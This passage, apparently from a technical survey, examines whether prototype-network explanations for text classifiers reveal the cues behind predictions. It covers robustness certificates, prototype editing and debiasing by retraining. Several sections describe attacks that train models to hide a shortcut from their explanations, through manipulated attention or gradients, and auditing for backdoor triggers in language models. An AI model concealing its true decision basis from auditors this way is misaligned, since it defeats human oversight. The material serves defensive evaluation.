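The experiment is an existence proof that a prototype network can react strongly to a cue while barely showing it in the explanation. Producing this behavior required full access to the network and retraining it for that purpose. The experiment covered one architecture and two image tasks, with three runs each. Baniecki and Biecek set the attack's strength by hand and expect that tuning would have made it more successful. The predictions also changed, whereas in the evidence-deletion test the prediction stays the same and its basis changes. In both cases, a cue decides the label without appearing in the explanation.

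An earlier experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues is closer to how a shortcut might arise by accident. They compressed the training images of 100 out of 200 bird species and trained a prototype network in the usual way, without trying to hide anything. When they gave the network uncompressed images of those species, the similarity to the top prototype fell sharply and accuracy dropped, so the compression had affected its decisions. A tester who recorded the similarities would have noticed the change. The pictures of the prototypes gave no useful indication of it, so a user looking at them would probably have missed it.

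Baniecki and Biecek also showed that the prototypes a network displays can be only loosely tied to its predictions. They replaced the prototypes of a bird classifier with parts of car photographs, and one version still identified 85.7% of the birds correctly, compared with 87.2% with bird prototypes. The smallest network's accuracy dropped more, from 84.5% to 77.8%. A bird's eye matched a headlight, for instance, which obviously doesn't explain the prediction. The mismatch would have been much harder to spot if the substitutes had been photographs of similar birds.

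### The nearest experiments on text

No one seems to have published a comparable experiment on a text prototype network. For other kinds of explanation, researchers have shown that a text classifier can rely on one feature while its explanation points to others.

The closest case concerns attention weights, which people sometimes read as showing which words a model used. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained classifiers to put little attention on certain words. One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, in data where gender helped predict the answer. In a recurrent network, the share of attention on words such as "she" and "Mr." fell from 50.3% to 0.08%, but accuracy stayed at 96.4%. A network without access to those words reached only 93.3%, so the one with altered attention was still using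 them. People who saw the altered attention weights tended to believe that the classifiers ignored gender.

Hiding a feature this way doesn't always work. On a sentiment task, a simpler classifier lost its ability to use the words when its attention to them fell from 48.4% to 8.7%, and its accuracy dropped from 70.7% to 48.4%, roughly the level of guessing.

Gradients can be manipulated in a similar way. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) combined a text model with a second model that dominated the combined model's gradients but didn't affect its predictions. Explanations based on the gradients then marked irrelevant words, such as stop words, as important.

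Neither result carries over directly to prototypes, because one can't change the similarities at will without changing the class scores. But the encoder can still map different words to similar vectors, and the same-vector argument depends on that part of the network.

*When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) examines hidden triggers in language models that return a label along with a written reason or a quotation from the text. The auditor doesn't know the trigger. Because an attacker may also have manipulated the explanation, the method tests whether the quoted evidence supports the label on its own and whether different parts of the input lead to the same prediction. A tester can adapt the second check to a prototype network, which doesn't quote evidence, by splitting a long review and classifying each part separately. If the only part classified as positive contains no praise, the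 tester has a reason to look for a cue there.

### When stable prototypes are justified

Defenders of prototype networks can reply that the explanations were never meant to identify the words behind a prediction. Das and colleagues contrast ProtoTEx with methods that attribute a prediction to parts of the input. They argue that these methods may be less useful for difficult tasks, where people need expertise to judge a text, and that similar training examples can help users develop an intuition. Hoffmann and colleagues describe their criticism as a call for caution and don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful.

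This reply is fair, but it limits what the explanation can prove. If the neighbours don't identify the words behind a prediction, they aren't evidence that the network ignored a rating or a person's gender. A review may resemble the positive reviews shown beside it even if the network never used the praise in it to make the prediction.

A second reply is that prototypes should stay the same when the meaning does, which fits the case Sourati and colleagues make for robustness. If someone replaces "delicious" with "superb", the prediction will depend on a different word, but the reason is still praise for the food. A display that changed after every such swap would be a nuisance. A change in the decision basis is therefore a problem only when the new basis isn't legitimate evidence for the task.

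Stable prototypes look the same in both situations, so the tester has to compare other observations:

| Observation | Justified stability | False reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| People compare the two texts | The meaning is the same | The evidence for the label is gone |
| Tester removes the suspected cue from the edited text | The label stays | The label changes |
| Tester reverses the evidence but keeps the cue ("Honestly, the food was awful") | The label and the prototypes change | Both stay the same |
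| Tester makes the same edit for a network trained without the cue | The label stays | The label changes |

The third observation is the hardest test because the text now contradicts the label. Some networks will pass it but still give false reassurance on neutral texts, where no evidence opposes the cue.

Deletions could also show whether stability was justified in the Diocese of Barra example, where the prototypes stayed the same after the attack. If deleting "Barra" changed the label in both the original and the attacked text, that would be good evidence that it was. If the label depended on "Barra" in one version and on an unrelated word in the other, the prototypes would have stayed the same despite an important change in the basis for the decision. Sourati and colleagues don't report such deletions, so the example is consistent with either explanation.

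The tester can also delete parts of the displayed neighbours. In the toy example, suppose the network explains "We had the soup, 9/10" by showing "The food was delicious". Deleting the rating moves the input away from the positive prototype, and deleting the praise moves the neighbour away, so the two texts are close to the prototype for different reasons. If the network had displayed "Wonderful soup" for "The food was delicious", deleting the praise would have moved both texts away, because they would have been close to the prototype for the same reason.

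## What to change in a model that fails

A test failure can come from the encoder, the last layer or the display, and repairing one may not fix the others. The repairs below are matched to failures according to where each failure arises, but nobody appears to have tested these pairings as a set.

| Failure | What to change first | Tests to run again |
|---|---|---|
| The network relies on an illegitimate cue | Retrain on data in which the cue doesn't predict the label | Accuracy with the cue reversed, then the evidence-deletion test |
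| The displayed neighbours hide a cue that the network uses | Show more neighbours, highlight words or add prototypes | Count of the cue among neighbours, with a control network |
| Small edits flip the label | Loosen the clustering, use more than two prototypes or train on edited texts | Targeted attack, then the test for reliance on a cue |
| The list omits the prototypes that tipped the decision | Rank by contribution to the margin or constrain the weights | Displayed share of the margin change |
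| Harmless edits change the prototypes | Make the encoder's output change more slowly | Explanation shift, then the evidence-deletion test |
| The decision basis moves but the prototypes don't | Retrain the encoder or compare smaller units of text | Evidence-deletion test |

A better display lets readers see the shortcut but doesn't remove it. That may be enough if a person checks every prediction, but not if the network runs without human review.

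### Training settings

Sourati and colleagues tested which settings affect robustness by varying one at a time, keeping the others at their best values, and averaging the results over encoders and attacks. Attacks succeeded more often when the clustering loss had a larger weight or when the network had only two prototypes. Above two, the number of prototypes made little difference. The distance function and the weights of the interpretability and separation losses had no observable effect.

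Two prototypes are too few to separate many classes, but the effect of clustering is harder to explain. Sourati and colleagues suggest that tight clustering makes the vectors less diverse. However, the standard deviation of the transformed distances between texts and prototypes was about nine times larger with a clustering weight of 10 ($1.5\times10^{-6}$) than with a weight of 0.9 ($1.7\times10^{-7}$). These figures don't support the explanation unless the transformation reverses the scale or the paper swaps the two figures.

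The final version of the paper no longer credits the interpretability loss with the largest contribution to robustness. In the first version, removing this loss from a network with a BART encoder consistently lowered its scores on edited texts, Euclidean distance beat cosine distance, and 64 prototypes did worse than 16. None of these effects appears in the final version.

The experiments differed, so both sets of results could be correct. Training could change the whole encoder in the first version, but only its last layer in the final version. Removing a loss is also a bigger change than adjusting its weight. A tester who trains the whole encoder shouldn't assume that the interpretability loss is irrelevant. The displayed neighbours would also mean little without that loss.

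A prototype layer doesn't make up for a weak encoder. When Sourati and colleagues added one to a small convolutional network in the first version, the network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 67.7 to 57.2 on news articles with word edits and from 90.4 to 80.1 on the original articles.

Trying several settings takes little computing time. With 16 prototypes, training took at most about 5% longer than without any, and each experiment took between ten minutes and two hours on three graphics cards. But the changes that help against attacks also affect the display. With looser clustering, training texts can lie farther from every prototype, so the displayed neighbours may represent fewer of those texts. Adding prototypes makes it more likely that a cue gets its own prototype, but also produces more matches by chance. After either change, the tester should therefore recount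 how often the cue appears among the neighbours.

Training on edited texts doesn't stop a network from relying on ratings, because synonym swaps leave them unchanged.

### Weights that hide the deciding prototype

In the restaurant review example, the least similar of the four prototypes listed contributed the most because its weight was 8.07. Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, regard unconstrained weights like this as a flaw in most prototype networks. In their example, PIP-Net, an image network, classified a fish crow as a raven. The most similar prototype showed feathers and correctly indicated a crow, but a less similar one, which showed a hooked beak, had a larger weight.

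Their remedy is a last layer whose weights are probabilities. Let $d_j(x)$ be the strength of the match with prototype $j$, from 0 to 1. Each class distributes a total weight of 1 between matches that should be present, with weights $a_{c,j}$, and matches that should be absent, with weights $b_{c,j}$:

$$p_c(x)=\sum_j\big[a_{c,j}\,d_j(x)+b_{c,j}\,(1-d_j(x))\big],\qquad \sum_j(a_{c,j}+b_{c,j})=1.$$

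With this layer, no class can win through large weights alone. On a benchmark of bird photographs, it raised PIP-Net's accuracy from 84.3% to 87.8%. When Saralajew and colleagues allowed only evidence from presence, accuracy fell to 28.6%. The layer therefore needs evidence from absence as well as normalised weights, and readers have to understand explanations such as "not a cardinal, because it lacks a broad beak". The published tests cover only images.

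### From a distance margin to a guaranteed radius

A failed attack shows only that one search found no damaging edit. A guarantee covers every change up to a stated size.

Take a network in which the nearest prototype decides the label. Let $d_+$ be the distance from a text's vector to the nearest prototype of the predicted class, and $d_-$ the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. If the vector moves by $r$, each distance changes by at most $r$. The label therefore can't change as long as $d_++r<d_--r$, which gives a safe radius of

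$$\varepsilon=\frac{d_--d_+}{2}.$$

This radius applies to the encoder's output, whereas an attacker changes its input. A Lipschitz bound connects the two by limiting how fast the output can change. An encoder $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ around $x$ if, for every other input $x'$,

$$\lVert f(x')-f(x)\rVert\le L\,\lVert x'-x\rVert.$$

Khalid and Paaßen (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training*, prove that the label is then safe within a radius of $\varepsilon/L$ around the input, because an input change smaller than $\varepsilon/L$ moves the output by less than $\varepsilon$. For example, if $d_+=2$, $d_-=5$ and $L=3$, the safe radius is 1.5 at the output and 0.5 at the input.

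Most text prototype networks use a weighted sum instead. If the distances are unsquared, none can change by more than the output vector moves, so the smallest change in similarity that can overturn a lead, given earlier as $M(x)/\sum_j|v_j|$, is also a safe radius at the output. Large weights shrink this radius unless they also increase the lead. With more than two classes, the tester takes the smallest value over all rival classes.

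Saralajew and colleagues derive a bound for their own last layer, in which the match $d_j(x)=\exp(-\lVert x-p_j\rVert/\sigma_j)$ fades with distance at a rate set by $\sigma_j$. If the layer uses only evidence from presence, their bound simplifies to

$$r\ge\frac{\sigma_{\min}}{2}\,\min_{c\ne y}\ln\frac{p_y(x)}{p_c(x)}.$$

Here $r$ is the size of the smallest change that could flip a correct label $y$, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest $\sigma_j$. A change of size $r$ can multiply or divide each match by at most $e^{r/\sigma_{\min}}$. The denominator contains a 2 because, in the worst case, the correct class's matches are divided by this factor and its rival's are multiplied by it.

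They tested the guarantee on handwritten digits, using networks without an encoder that compare pixels directly with the prototypes. The last two columns show how many images kept their correct label under an attack of size 1 and how many were guaranteed to keep it under every change of that size.

| Network | Accuracy | Correct under attack | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest prototype decides (GLVQ) | 80.5% | 59.6% | 32.3% |
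| Probability weights, ordinary training | 87.4% | 68.1% | 0.2% |
| Probability weights, trained for the guarantee | 87.8% | 62.8% | 15.2% |

True robustness lies between the last two columns, because an attack can miss a damaging change and the guarantee can underestimate robustness. Training for the guarantee raised the guaranteed share by 15 points, but the share that withstood the attack fell by 5 points. A tester who compares networks by guarantee alone could therefore choose one that does worse under attack.

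With an encoder, this bound holds only in the encoder's space, so the tester also needs $L$. Khalid and Paaßen encourage a small $L$ during training by adding random noise to each image and penalising the encoder if its output moves too far. This doesn't prove that the bound holds, because random noise rarely produces the worst change. On three image datasets, prototypes and this penalty together withstood a simple gradient attack better than either alone. On two of them, changes that a person would ignore still flipped predictions, and Khalid and Paaßen call the robustness unsatisfactory.

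### Why the radius is not a number of word swaps

Unlike a pixel, a word can't be changed by a tiny amount, and how far a swap moves the text's vector in the encoder's space depends on the words and the sentence around them. To turn a radius into a number of swaps, the tester needs $K$, the largest distance that any allowed swap can move the vector, starting from any text the attacker could reach. The label is then safe for $n$ swaps if $nK<\varepsilon$. In the example above, with $\varepsilon=1.5$, a $K$ of 0.4 would guarantee three swaps and a $K$ of 2 would guarantee none. Trying many swaps and taking the largest movement gives only a lower bound on $K$, so it can't guarantee that the label is safe.

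The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) makes the same point about the usual Lipschitz constant and recommends measuring text changes by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) built convolutional text classifiers with a Lipschitz bound based on this distance. On AG News, they could guarantee a correct label for 38.80% of articles after any one-character edit and for 13.93% after any two.

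That is a small allowance for word attacks. Changing "film" to "films" takes one character edit, but changing "film" to "movie" takes five. It can also be too large, since two edits turn "happy" into "unhappy" and one turns "7/10" into "4/10". A guarantee also covers these edits, even though some of them should change the label.

*CERT-ED* (2024) obtains a guarantee for the same distance by smoothing, which combines a classifier's predictions on many randomly altered copies of a text. Smoothing needs no Lipschitz bound, so a tester could apply it to an existing prototype network. But each copy would have its own similarities to the prototypes, so a single list of prototypes would no longer explain the combined prediction.

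A model with any of these guarantees can still rely on a shortcut. An encoder whose output changes more slowly with its input may even make it easier for the basis of a decision to shift unnoticed, because it keeps the vectors of slightly different texts close together. The evidence-deletion test should therefore follow any repair of this kind.

### Editing the prototypes

If a prototype displays a rating, the most direct response is to replace it. Friedrich and colleagues built iProto-Trex, an interactive version of their network that lets users do this. Users can remove, add or replace a prototype, and the system then retrains the last layer. If they dislike a prototype but don't know what should replace it, they can have the system relearn it while the others stay fixed. They can also shorten a displayed text, as long as its vector keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the original.

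A softer option steers a prototype $p$ towards the vector $p_{\text{new}}$ of a text the user suggests. The user sets a certainty $c$ between 0 and 1, and training adds a reward proportional to

$$\min\big(\mathrm{sim}(p,p_{\text{new}}),\,c\big).$$

The pull stops once the similarity reaches $c$. (The printed formula takes the larger of the two values, which would exert no pull below $c$, but the reported behaviour fits the smaller.)

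Friedrich and colleagues demonstrated this on a long complaint about customer service, for which the user suggested "They offer a bad service."

| Change | Accuracy on Yelp | Displayed text afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.64% | The original complaint |
| Relearn the prototype | 93.80% | Another long complaint, about a delivery service |
| Steer with $c=0.5$ | 93.81% | The same delivery complaint |
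| Steer with $c=0.9$ | 93.79% | A shorter complaint about food and service |
| Steer with $c=1$ | 93.79% | The user's sentence |

At $c=0.5$ the suggestion had no effect, because any two clearly negative prototypes were already more similar than that. The accuracy gains are about as large as the uncertainty across training runs, which was 0.16 points for the unedited network. Users can therefore change the explanation with little or no loss of accuracy, but the experiment doesn't show that their edits improve the predictions.

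The edited prototypes still affected the network's predictions. On film reviews, removing the top prototype lowered accuracy from 80.24% to 70.76%, close to the drop before editing. This supports the link between prototypes and scores, but not the link between words and vectors, which the edits don't change.

The toy encoder from the previous section gives both "We had the soup, 9/10" and "The food was delicious" a vector of 1. Suppose the positive prototype displays the soup review, and a user replaces it with the other review. The prototype's vector is still 1, so no prediction changes. The explanation looks better, but the replacement has removed the only visible sign of the shortcut.

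Removing a prototype can work if the whole effect of a cue passes through it. However, retraining the last layer on the original data can undo the repair, because the cue still predicts the label in that data and other prototypes may respond weakly to it. The weights can shift considerably; in the restaurant example, the weight of P4 rose from 3.04 to 5.02 after the interaction, although its displayed text stayed the same. The tester should recompute how much of the cue's effect passes through each remaining prototype, and retrain the last layer on data in which the cue does not predict the label.

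### Retraining on balanced groups

Ravuru and Srivastava create such data from the patterns that passed their verification. For each pattern, they group the training texts by label and by whether the pattern is present, then sample equally from each group. Each pattern is a piece of code, so nobody has to label the groups by hand.

They compared several ways of using the groups. The simplest, deep feature reweighting, freezes the encoder and refits only the last layer. Another, product of experts, trains the classifier together with a small model that sees only the patterns. The small model accounts for what the patterns predict, so the classifier gains less from learning them. The best version for language inference also gave more weight to texts from rare groups.

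| Test | Method | Classifier | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, accuracy | Product of experts with group weights | BERT | 52.4% | 65.0% |
| HANS, accuracy | Product of experts with group weights | RoBERTa | 74.5% | 78.6% |
| Toxic comments, worst group | Last layer only | BERT | 59.0% | 71.8% |
| Toxic comments, worst group | Last layer only | RoBERTa | 55.7% | 72.1% |

On HANS, the test for the word-overlap shortcut, guessing would score about 50%. BERT gained 12.58 points there, although its score after retraining had a standard deviation of 4.4 points over three runs. For the toxic comments, from the CivilComments dataset, the measure is accuracy on the worst of 16 groups. Each group pairs a label with one of eight identities that a comment can mention. Ravuru and Srivastava compare their results with the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached in 2023 using hand-labelled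 groups. BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

No method worked best on both tasks. Refitting the last layer didn't help BERT on language inference and lowered its ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points. Erasing the directions in BERT's vectors that encoded the patterns reduced accuracy by about 15 points. A pattern is worth treating only if the network uses it. On IMDB, where verification had found no shortcuts, balancing the data on sentiment words changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

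None of these classifiers had a prototype layer. To carry the results over, someone would first have to show that the prototypes separate the cue from the evidence. Let $a_j$ be the average change in similarity to prototype $j$ when the tester adds the cue to a neutral text, and $b_j$ the change when the tester adds real evidence. For two classes, refitting the last layer can remove the cue's average effect only if there are weight differences $v_j$ with

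$$\sum_j v_j a_j\approx0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_j v_j b_j>0.$$

If each $a_j$ is the same positive multiple of the corresponding $b_j$, as is true of the toy encoder, no such weights exist and the encoder has to change. The tester can estimate both sets of values from the evidence-deletion test by comparing the neutral version with the version that adds only the cue and with the version that adds only the evidence.

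If the encoder changes, every training text gets a new vector, so the neighbours displayed earlier are out of date. A convincing experiment would repeat the projection and then show that accuracy rises on the worst group, that the cue is no more common among the neighbours than in their class, and that fewer predictions stay the same when only the cue remains.

Some evidence suggests that a prototype layer can help with the first of these. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) replaced the last layer of ordinary classifiers with several prototype classifiers, each trained to use different features and examples. Across nine datasets, this often gave higher worst-group accuracy than earlier methods. But worst-group accuracy doesn't show whether a reader could find a shortcut in the displayed neighbours.

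### Retesting with fresh cues and attacks

A tester who keeps adjusting a network until it passes one test may end up with a network that passes only that test. Suppose a useless repair has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tester tries ten such repairs independently, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. To avoid this, the tester reserves some cues, attacks and texts before the first repair:

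1. Choose the repair and its settings using validation texts and the original cue and attack. Keep the unrepaired network for comparison.
2. Repeat the failed test. A pass shows that the repair had its intended effect on the known problem, but not that it works more widely.
3. Plant a reserved cue of another type in fresh training data, such as an ordered pair if the original was a single word. Train one network with the full repair procedure and one without it. If the procedure includes a search for shortcuts, the people running it shouldn't know the cue.
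4. Check whether each network uses the new cue. If the repair was meant to remove shortcuts, the repaired network should use it less. If it was meant to improve the display, both networks should use the cue, and readers should find it more often in the repaired one.
5. Attack the repaired network directly with a reserved method and new texts. If the tester tuned the network against TextFooler, BAE and DeepWordBug are suitable because they choose different changes. Edits that fooled the old network aren't enough. People should check a sample of the successful edits.
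6. Measure explanation shift on the edited texts and run the evidence-deletion test with the new cue.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 with several training runs and report all of them, along with accuracy on ordinary texts.

If the repair fails at any point after step 2, the reserved material has become part of the tuning, so the next attempt needs a new cue, a new attack and new texts.
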